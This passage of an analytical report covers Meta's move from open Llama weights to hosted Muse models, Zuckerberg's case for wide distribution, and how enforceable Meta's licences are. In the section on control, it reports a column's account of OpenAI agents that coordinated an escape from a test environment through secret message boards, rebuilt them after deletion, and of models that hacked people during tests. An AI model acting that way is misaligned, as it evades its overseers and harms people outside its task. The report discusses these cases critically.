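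Wang's August 2025 memo remains the clearest description of FAIR's job, which is long-term research that feeds into MSL's models. FAIR no longer makes Meta's main language models, but its practice of publishing has continued in other areas. In *Reimagining Independence*, a July 2026 post filed under "Open Source", Meta described how researchers at the University of Pittsburgh were using SAM and DINO, two families of image models that began at FAIR, for assistive robots. These models matter much less than language models to Meta's competition with OpenAI, which may be why publishing them remained uncontroversial.

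### Two explanations for the change in policy

On one reading, Meta's policy became less open because the people there who believed in openness lost power. Pineau and LeCun left, FAIR shrank, and control of the language models passed to recruits from companies that generally kept their best models closed.

FAIR's decline is a weak explanation for Meta's move towards closed models, because FAIR lost control of Llama in early 2024 and GenAI then published the weights of five more generations, from Llama 3 to Llama 4. GenAI's leaders were willing to publish them, and one of them, vice-president Paluri, called it "ridiculous" to confine AI to an API. LeCun's departure came too late to explain the change, since he was still at Meta when Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 about keeping models closed. GenAI's loss of power that summer would be a better explanation, but Wang's division went on to publish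 weights too. Wang said in August 2026 that Meta was preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin".

The reorganisation probably changed who advised Zuckerberg more than it changed who made the decisions. None of the published memos gives Wang, or anyone before him, the final say on releasing weights. In 2023 Meta's chief lawyer took her warnings about open-source AI to Zuckerberg, and LeCun had to press for an open release. Zuckerberg seems to have become more involved since then. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Kantrowitz (2026) discussed Zuckerberg's "founder mode" in AI with Bosworth, and Finviz mentioned reports that Wang felt "suffocated" by Zuckerberg's oversight. Those reports are weaker evidence than the memos,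 but they are consistent with the rest.

The other reading is that Llama 4's weak reception caused both the reorganisation and the new policy. The evidence that it caused the reorganisation is strong, because Zuckerberg, LeCun and Bosworth agree on this despite disagreeing about a lot else. Zuckerberg said so on the podcast, LeCun said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved, and Bosworth called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything".

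The evidence that Llama 4's failure also changed the release policy is much weaker, because a bad model alone isn't a reason to keep the next one closed. Financial pressure may connect the two. Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Wang recalled the finance chief, Susan Li, warning him at the end of 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A company under that pressure has more reason to sell access to its best model. However, the pressure explains the closed launch of Muse Spark in 2026 better than it explains what Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025, and Meta might have spent as much if Llama 4 had been a success.

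Wang's April 2025 memo would help settle the matter. If he advised Zuckerberg to close the next model, the newcomers deserve more of the credit or blame, but neither man mentioned such advice in the account Witman retold. Meta's plans from before Llama 4's release would help even more, because if Meta already intended to keep Behemoth's successors closed, neither the newcomers nor the bad reception can have been the original cause. Records of the decision on Muse Spark could also show whether Wang's team argued for closing it over the objections of longer-serving staff, or whether hardly anyone objected.

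## What Meta said in 2025 about closing models, and what it released in 2026

On 30 July 2025, a month after announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Zuckerberg published a short letter about the AI the lab would build. He left open whether outsiders would be able to download it. Meta launched MSL's first model in April 2026 but did not release the weights. In August 2026 it began publishing weights again, but not those of its best models.

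### The letter of 30 July 2025

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote mostly about products. Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than people, and he wanted everyone to have a personal version, on devices such as glasses, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

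He discussed weights in a few sentences near the end. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Meta would therefore have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

Read literally, this warning covers only superintelligence, which Meta did not have, so it allowed Meta to keep publishing every model it could then build. But Zuckerberg also wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, so he seems to have expected the warning to matter soon. He did not say what ability would make a model too dangerous to publish, or who would decide.

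Reporters noticed the sentence at once. Bellan (2025) described it in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* as a signal "smuggled into the letter". Engadget recalled in *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* that Zuckerberg had once said "fuck that" about closed platforms. But he had never promised to publish everything, and in a 2024 podcast interview he had said that Meta would stop if a model's abilities made publication irresponsible.

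Earlier in July, The New York Times had reported that senior people at MSL, including Wang, had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Meta answered that its position on open source had not changed and that it expected to train a mix of open and closed models. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and people in a new division will discuss many plans they never carry out. Still, the report is the best evidence that the newcomers wanted a change before Zuckerberg wrote about one.

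### What Zuckerberg told investors the same day

Meta held its quarterly call with investors a few hours later. Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed now that Meta was spending so much on infrastructure. According to Meta's transcript (2025), Zuckerberg replied that it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always published some of its models but not others, and that he expected it to remain a leader in publishing models.

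He then gave two reasons for withholding some models. One was the safety concern from his letter. The other was that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so Meta had to ask whether publishing them was helpful or was "primarily helping competitors".

Zuckerberg was right that Meta had never published all its models. It had held back a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, the speech and video versions of Llama 3, and Behemoth. But in each generation of Llama, it had published the strongest language model it finished. Keeping that model closed would be a change, and his answer was vague enough to allow it.

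Size is a weak reason for withholding weights, because people who cannot run a large model themselves can rent it from a cloud company, as many did with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta later published a model twice that size. Zuckerberg's remark about competitors is more informative, because the organisations best able to run a huge model themselves are other large technology companies, which Meta had little reason to help. In his public letter, he mentioned only safety.

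Another analyst, Ron Josey of Citi, asked how the next models would help Meta's assistant, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg talked about Llama 4.1 and did not mention Behemoth.

### Muse Spark

MSL built its first model over nine months under the code name Avocado, according to Capital Brief. Meta released it as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, so the work must have begun in about July 2025, the month of Zuckerberg's letter. The timing suggests he had this model in mind when he wrote about being careful, though it doesn't prove that Meta had already decided to keep the model closed.

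Muse Spark was much better than its predecessors. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the company's new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, in a mode where several copies of the model reason in parallel. Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at long autonomous tasks. Muse Spark was to replace the models behind Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook within weeks.

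Meta gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the weights. The reason in Zuckerberg's letter did not clearly apply, since Meta described Muse Spark as only a first step towards superintelligence and judged it within safe margins for the severe risks it had measured. But Meta made that judgement for a hosted model, and credited the model's refusals partly to "system-level guardrails", which someone running their own copy could leave out. Muse Spark could therefore have been safe enough to offer in an app but not to release for download. Meta did not say whether it had reached that conclusion.

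Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He did not say which models or when.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. It reported large gains in coding and in using tools and computers, which were among the weaknesses it had listed in April. It also opened its developer interface, the Meta Model API, as a public preview, so outside developers could now build on Muse Spark.

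Between April and early September Meta released four versions of Muse Spark, all of which ran on servers it controlled. This was much closer to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment than the Llama releases had been.

### Muse Glimmer and the promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

On 10 August 2026 Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. It promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which had come out five days earlier, in the coming weeks. The same day it published an essay of about 6,500 words by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. He had made some of the same arguments in the Wall Street Journal in July, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), he said that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and that he wanted people to understand his values first.

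Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. Meta designed it for agents that run all the time on a person's own computer, and it needs only one consumer graphics card, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). At two bytes per weight, the file would be 60 gigabytes, more than such cards can hold, but rounding the weights to four bits reduces it to 15 gigabytes. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat models of similar size from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families at several agent tasks.

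Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, much as it had distilled Maverick from Behemoth. Distillation lets a company give developers a useful model without releasing the weights of the stronger model it came from.

Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that MSL was up and running. PPC Land, a marketing news site, observed that "some" and "soon" left Meta with a lot of freedom over which models to release and when. "Resume" also implied that Meta had paused its releases, although Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2025 that his thinking hadn't particularly changed. Meta did not publish the weights of any of its main language models in the 16 months between Llama 4 and Glimmer.

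Zuckerberg's explanation for the gap was also new. He had previously talked about safety and competitors, and now he implied that the laboratory had needed time to get going. That may explain why nothing came out in 2025, but not why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, when the laboratory was running well enough to build the model and put it into Meta's apps.

### Why Zuckerberg thinks wide distribution is safer

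Zuckerberg cited safety in the 2025 letter as a reason to be careful about publishing weights. In the 2026 essay, he used it to argue for spreading AI as widely as possible, and called "balance of power" the foundation of safety.

He argued that because people want incompatible things, no technical method can make one system serve everybody's interests, so "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He believed that whoever controlled such a system would impose their own values on everyone else, however good their intentions. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

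He supported this with three hypothetical cases. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, the courts would become unfair, but if everyone had one, they would be fairer. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, no computer would be safe, but if everyone had one, people could find and fix the flaws in all computers. A single business with superintelligence would crush its rivals, while an economy in which every business had it would be more dynamic.

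Zuckerberg also redefined alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He said most laboratories treated it as a way to enforce one central set of values, whereas Meta would try to make each agent share the goals of the person using it. He reasoned that people would not adopt agents they couldn't trust, so if billions of people were using and scrutinising them, alignment would have been solved. But widespread use doesn't prove that a system is trusted or safe. Billions of people use social networks that many of them distrust, and users can't easily notice a fault that appears only in rare situations.

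The case for spreading AI is strongest in cybersecurity. Zuckerberg argued that widely used open-source systems had proved more secure because more people could find and repair flaws. He cited Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. The argument depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers find them, and many organisations are slow to update their software.

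The argument that defenders can use the same model as attackers is much weaker for biological weapons, because a laboratory with that model may still need months to develop a vaccine. Zuckerberg was also less confident here, writing that the risk called for "additional humility". He noted that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so, perhaps because there was little money in it. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy", but Meta could do this only for its next model because it cannot recall weights it has already released.

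Meta's releases also didn't fully match the argument. A free app would spread access to superintelligence, but the company running it could change the terms or cut people off. People with their own copy of the weights don't depend on the company in this way. If the danger is that a few companies will have too much power, it matters most to publish the weights of the strongest models. PPC Land pointed out that Zuckerberg compared a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it, and left out the case where everyone has some access but some people have much more. Meta's releases that autumn produced this case.

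### The objection about control

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that Zuckerberg's essay treated safety as a question of who has AI and largely left out whether people can control the systems at all.

The column cited the recent case of OpenAI's agents, which had used secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment and had rebuilt the boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. It also cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. The developers had trouble containing these models on their own machines, so it is hard to see how giving everyone a copy would help. The column also complained that Zuckerberg had no plan for "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

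At least one senior person at Meta shared some of this concern. Dawn Song, then its vice-president for AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who had signed a statement in July asking the US government for a way to slow and oversee AI development.

Zuckerberg does not seem to have answered the column directly, but he had discussed control in the essay. *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* (Bernoff, 2026) quoted the essay's main passages and objected to nearly all of them. Zuckerberg wanted as many people and businesses as possible to have different agents that would "check and compete with each other". He also wanted several laboratories to build models with different values, and people to direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals. He thought that under those conditions even an AI system that set its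 own goals would not necessarily be harmful.

This is a reasonable answer to the risk that one system will go wrong while most others work, but the column has the better argument on control. The answer doesn't help much if many systems go wrong together. A million copies of one popular model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, so they can't be relied on to catch one another's mistakes. Different laboratories also train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models may share faults too. Zuckerberg also assumed that most agents would serve their owners, which the break-outs had called into question.

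Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, opposed Meta's project whether the resulting model was hosted or open-weight. He described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment", according to Fortune (2026). He wanted governments to arrange a pause.

Zuckerberg did make one promise that was not in his 2025 letter. He said a committee of independent directors would approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Heath called this a meaningful check, but noted that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him decide who sits on the board. The promise also doesn't give the committee the power to make Meta release a model that meets the criteria.

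### Muse Wonder, Muse Spark Open and Muse Ember

Within a month, in early September, Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3. It still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Wang called the new version competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model. Constantin pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Publishing 1.3's weights would therefore probably not have spared Meta much regulation. By early December Meta had not published them.

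On 12 October Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as hosted models only. Meta built them on larger base models than it had used for Muse Spark 1.3, and reported that this helped them with tasks it had not trained them for. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert ranked them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta offered Wonder through its API, and Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding tool.

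Zuckerberg's reasons from July 2025 would all apply to Wonder. It was larger than Spark, its weights would have been useful to Meta's competitors, and it was closer to superintelligence than anything Meta had built before. Meta could also now charge for access, a reason he did not give on the call. It is hard to tell from the outside which of these mattered most.

Meta published Muse Spark Open three days later, more than nine weeks after promising to release it in the coming weeks. It came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but performed worse, so many observers suspected it was version 1.3 damaged by extra safety training. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2, which Wang had said Meta was preparing to open. If so, the extra training had lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability by only one point. Meta wrote that the training should make the model harder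 to misuse "without system guardrails", but still advised developers to add their own.

Muse Spark Open was therefore two steps behind Meta's best model when it came out. Lambert also placed it behind two Chinese open-weight models from the summer, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. But he estimated that it and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. The weights came with a custom licence that restricts large businesses, which Lambert thought might put some developers off.

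Meta launched Muse Ember, a small model, through its API on 9 November without publishing the weights, although its earlier releases suggested that it kept back only large new models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Ember as suited to the routine work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting facts from long documents. Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and cost about 14 cents a task compared with 41 cents for Haiku.

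Ember can't have been too big for other people to use, and Meta did not present it as a step towards superintelligence. The most likely reason for hosting it instead of publishing the weights is commercial. Meta charges 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, and other companies could sell the same model for less if they had the weights.

As of December 2026, Meta's policy was to keep its strongest models on its own servers and to publish the weights of some smaller or older ones when it chose to.

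## What the licences forbid and whether Meta can enforce them

Once Meta has published a model's weights, the licence is its main remaining way to control how people use them. Companies with a reputation to protect have good reasons to obey the licence. Meta would find it hard to enforce the terms against anyone else, and it does not appear to have ever sued over a breach.

### The community licence from Llama 2 to Llama 4

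The community licence for Llama 2 replaced LLaMA's non-commercial terms in July 2023, and Meta revised it several times in the next two years.

| Version | Using its output to train other models | Required name and label | Users based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | None | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3 | Only Llama 3 and its derivatives | Name begins "Llama 3"; label "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Same rights as others |
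| Llama 3.1 | Allowed | Name begins "Llama"; label "Built with Llama" | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3.2 | Allowed | As for Llama 3.1 | No rights to the models that accept images |
| Llama 3.3 | Allowed | As for Llama 3.1 | Full rights in practice, as the model handles only text |
| Llama 4 | Allowed | As for Llama 3.1 | No rights to either released model |

The limit on large companies stayed the same throughout. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company needs Meta's permission if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta can refuse for any reason. The total includes users of everything the company offers, including hardware, not just the feature that runs on Llama. Because users are counted only for the month before release, a company that passed 700 million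 later can keep using Llama 4, though it would need permission for a later version with the same clause. Only a handful of companies are this large, and several of them compete with Meta, so the clause probably has much more to do with business than with safety.

The rule on training other models also began as protection against competitors. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) banned using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the old rule more broadly, as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". By that description, the rule would have barred someone from using Llama 2's answers to train a simple spam filter, which the restriction's wording in the licence does not cover.

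Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's output if the new model's name begins with "Llama", even if that model contains none of Llama's weights. In Meta's example, a developer who uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write training data must call the resulting model "Llama Xxxx". For a company building a flagship model, having to put a rival's brand on it would be a serious drawback to using that data.

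Products that run on Llama must carry the label "Built with Llama", and Meta wants it displayed prominently. Meta accepts the label in the first few sentences of a blog post, but not on the last page of a four-page article.

### The acceptable use policy

All versions since Llama 2 have also had an acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding. Much of the policy bans things that are already crimes, such as fraud, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children. It also bans some lawful work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of the electric company in the city of Burlington, which could not use Llama to help manage the power grid but could use it for work unrelated to running the grid. Researchers and governments whose plans break the policy can email Meta to ask for an exception.

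Some of the terms are vague. Meta defines disinformation as false information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". Read literally, this definition covers a developer whose chatbot misleads a customer by mistake, as all chatbots sometimes do. Newer versions of the policy also forbid intentionally removing safety measures, although many people who fine-tune Llama do this openly.

The licence refers to the policy by its web address, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives the same address for the most recent copy. Meta could therefore respond to misuse it discovers after a release by adding a ban to the web page. It is doubtful, however, that the ban would bind people who had already downloaded the model. In 2007 the federal appeals court that covers California, whose law governs the licence, held in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* that a company could not bind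 a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website.

### The exclusion of users in the European Union

Meta also put the European exclusion in the policy, which withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that accept images as well as text) from people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so these users have no rights to Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the almost identically worded Llama 4 agreement don't mention the exclusion, and both even name Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for European users.

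Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it was withholding such models because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That may well be true, but the exclusion does little to protect people in Europe from any danger the models pose. A company based outside the EU can build a product on Llama 4, even using staff in its European offices, and sell it to Europeans. An employee who lives in the EU may use Llama 4 for a foreign employer but not for a personal project.

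### Termination and lawsuits

If a user breaks the licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model. The licence ends automatically for anyone who sues Meta or another party claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. A publisher that used Llama in its newsroom would lose its right to use the model on the day it sued over the training data. Users must cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads a third party to sue Meta. Meta provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability for it.

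### The two licences of 2026

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists Muse Glimmer's licence as Apache 2.0, which has none of these restrictions. Anyone may use, change and sell the model for any purpose. People who pass it on have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Meta cannot revoke the licence, though a user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent rights that came with it. Using Glimmer for fraud would be illegal but would not breach the licence. Meta therefore does not seem to consider a list of banned uses essential for safety, at least for a model of this size.

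The Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open is much stricter. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". According to Lambert, the conditions also apply to the model's output and to derivative models, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train models on the output. The licence does permit internal research.

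Riley and Lambert give conflicting accounts of who has to pay. Riley reported that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert put the threshold at $20 million a month across a company's entire business, and did not limit it to hosting companies. A hosting company with revenue of $5 million a month, or $60 million a year, would need an agreement under Riley's account but not Lambert's. A large carmaker that put the model in its own app would need one only under Lambert's.

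Riley's account is probably right. Lambert himself explained that developers set such thresholds to get a share of revenue from companies that resell access to their models, and a rule for hosting companies fits that purpose better. The monthly figure also matches a term in the licence for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, so Lambert may have confused the two licences. Meta mentioned only "limited commercial terms" in its announcement.

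### Why the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation object

The Open Source Initiative rejected the Llama 2 licence two days after the release. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, pointed to two of the ten criteria in its definition of open-source software. The 700-million-user limit breaks the criterion forbidding discrimination against persons or groups, and the acceptable use policy breaks the one forbidding discrimination against fields of endeavour. In February 2025 the Initiative repeated its objection to the newer Llama licences, which by then also excluded some Europeans. Llama also fails the Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI, partly because Meta has not described the training data in enough detail.

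The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned since 1985 for users' freedom to run and change software, reached the same conclusion about the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025. The foundation's most basic requirement is that people may run a program for any purpose, so a ban on harmful uses violates it as clearly as a ban on competing with Meta.

Under this rule, a licence that forbids fraud can't be open source, but fraud is illegal whatever the licence contains. Programmers also combine code from hundreds of sources, and if each author added a personal list of banned uses, nobody could be sure that the combination was lawful. The argument is somewhat weaker for AI models, since a product usually depends on only a few of them.

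Meta answered the Initiative in October 2024 by telling The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit today's models. That is a fair objection to the Initiative's rules on training data, which many developers also disputed. It does little to defend the user limit, which would break the older rules for ordinary software too. Meta's legal advice is more careful than its advertising. When asked whether Llama models are open source, Meta replies that they have "a bespoke commercial license" balancing open access with protections against misuse, without saying yes. *Llama (language model)*, an encyclopedia article, calls the licence "source-available", a common term for software that people can inspect but not use entirely freely.

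### The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act

In Europe the dispute over the name has legal consequences. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives the developers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation for regulators.
- Give documentation to companies that build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

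The Act exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright policy and training-data summary are still compulsory, so the exemption would not let Meta keep its training data entirely secret.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify. A developer may require credit and add proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. But a licence does not qualify if it imposes limits on companies above a certain number of users, or makes some of them obtain a separate commercial licence. Muse Glimmer's licence qualifies, but the Llama licence is disqualified by its 700-million-user limit, and the Muse Model License by its terms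 for hosting companies.

As Constantin noted, the exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times as many, so it would not have been exempt even under Apache 2.0. Muse Spark Open would pass the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens of training text, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Meta used roughly that much text for Llama 4 Scout, so Muse Spark Open may well be over the threshold too.

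Meta would therefore gain little from the exemption by changing the licences of its largest models. It could gain more by doing so for the smaller ones, and having less documentation to produce may have been one reason it chose Apache 2.0 for Glimmer.

### Copyright in model weights

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need Meta's permission to copy them. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that this is largely true in the United States. American copyright protects original expression by human authors, but software set the billions of numbers in Llama during training.

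Meta could answer that its staff designed the model, selected the training data and judged the results. It could also compare the weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though a machine produced the file. That comparison is weak, because compiling translates code that a programmer wrote, while no human-written version of the weights exists. Meta owns the copyright in its code for running Llama, but developers can write their own, as Gerganov did with llama.cpp.

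Meta might instead claim the EU's database right, which protects substantial investment in collecting data even if the result isn't creative. But the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight has no meaning without the others.

Even if copyright protects the weights, many breaches of the acceptable use policy might not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for California held that players who broke World of Warcraft's terms by using a program to play the game automatically had not infringed copyright. The court reasoned that the term they broke did not concern copying or any other right that copyright gives an owner. A court could easily take the same view of someone who used a lawful copy of Llama to write a fraudulent email.

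### Contracts and people who never agreed to one

Meta can also treat the licence as a contract, and a contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the same way. The best precedent for Meta is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc, with terms that limited them to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and resold the listings online. A federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Weights, like the listings, are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

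Henderson and Lemley doubted that Meta could rely on such a precedent today. Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state contract law, and courts have recently applied this principle more widely. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the website Genius against Google over copied song lyrics. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts by X's users. The Llama licence sends all disputes to California's courts, so the X decision is more relevant to Meta than the Chicago one, although it does not bind other judges.

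Henderson and Lemley thought that bans on training competing models were even less likely to survive than bans on harmful uses. They thought this was mostly good, because a company should not be able to create something like a copyright by contract or scare off honest researchers. They wanted legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) had instead proposed that developers use licences to restrict harmful uses of their models. Licences are quicker to introduce, since a company can write one in weeks while a law may take years. But that speed is not much use if courts won't enforce the licences, and Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument on enforceability.

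A contract also binds only people who have agreed to it. Meta's terms take effect when someone clicks "I Accept", or uses or distributes "any portion" of the model. Courts generally enforce agreements made by clicking. For agreements based only on use or distribution, they usually ask whether the person had fair notice of the terms. Someone who downloads a renamed derivative from a stranger may not know that Meta made the original. The judge in the ProCD case wrote that the software's licence would not affect a person who found the disc on the street.

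Meta tries to close this gap by requiring everyone who redistributes Llama to include a copy of the licence. This works as long as each of them complies. If someone leaves out the licence, Meta may have a claim against that person, but probably has no contract with anyone who downloads the model from them.

### Remedies and detection

If Meta won a contract case, it would normally receive damages covering its loss. Because it gives Llama away, a hobbyist who left off the "Built with Llama" label would owe it almost nothing. Meta could claim more from a huge company that should have negotiated a fee. Copyright offers much stronger remedies, with damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but Meta would first have to persuade a court that it owned a copyright in the weights.

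A takedown notice costs less than a lawsuit, and Meta sent several after LLaMA leaked. Under American law, a website that hosts other people's files can avoid liability by promptly removing material that a copyright owner complains about, so it has little reason to check whether the copyright is valid. If the uploader formally objects, however, the website can restore the file after about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Meta might prefer not to sue, because a court could rule that nobody owns a copyright in model weights, and AI companies could then no longer use the threat of a copyright claim to protect theirs.

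Meta can often detect breaches by people who publish derivative models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so anyone can compare two files and see that one came from the other. A model that runs inside a company's product is harder to identify, and Meta acknowledges that it "cannot access, view, or use" what people type into downloaded models or the answers they get.

### How far developers comply

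Two studies from 2025 measured how well developers follow licences on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, often in violation of the parent's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues) examined 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the developers dropped the model's restrictive terms and released their work under a permissive licence.

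These figures cover many licences besides Meta's. They also rely on what developers declare, and some may have picked a licence from a menu without thinking. A wrong label doesn't show that anyone used a model for a banned purpose, but it means the next person to download the model may never learn of the ban.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the best-known Llama derivatives, broke the naming rule because its name contains "Llama" but doesn't begin with it. Nvidia followed the rule with names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 and released it in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, while noting that the original had been released under Meta's. Lambert wrote that almost nobody displays the "Built with" label in products. He expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse licence, which he called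 unproven in court.

Large organisations seem to take the use restrictions more seriously. If American defence agencies had been willing to ignore the military ban, Meta's 2024 exception for them would have been pointless. But researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama without such permission.

### Three invented users

A start-up in Berlin building an app that reads photographed receipts would have no rights to Llama 4 or to the Llama 3.2 models that accept images. It could use Llama 3.3 on text that another program had extracted from the photographs, as long as it included the licence and displayed the label. Fine-tuning the model would not give the start-up a model developer's duties under the AI Act unless it took more than about a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning on the scale of Stanford's Alpaca takes far less.

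If the start-up used Llama 4 anyway, Meta would probably never notice, and might struggle to win a lawsuit if it did. The start-up's investors are a more immediate problem, because their lawyers will ask which licence covers the product. The start-up would do better to choose Muse Glimmer, which accepts images and has no European exclusion.

A messaging company with 800 million users needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4 if it had that many in March 2025, the month before the model came out. If it had 650 million then and grew later, it does not need permission. Permission for Muse Spark Open depends on revenue rather than users. According to Riley, the company can put that model in its own app for free but needs an agreement to sell access to it as a hosted service. Of the three users, this company is the one Meta could most easily sue, because its products are public, it can afford to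 pay damages, and Meta could put a figure on the unpaid fee. Its lawyers would know the arguments against enforcement, but the company would probably rather negotiate or choose another model than spend years testing them in court.

If an anonymous fraudster downloads Llama from a torrent and uses it to write scam messages to lonely pensioners, this breaks the acceptable use policy, and Meta may end the licence and demand that the fraudster delete the file. But Meta doesn't know who the fraudster is or that the messages came from Llama, and the fraudster may never have seen the licence. If the police make an arrest, prosecutors can use fraud laws without relying on Meta's terms. Renting the model from a hosting company would be riskier for the fraudster, because the company could find the messages in its logs and close the account.

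## What Meta tested before each release

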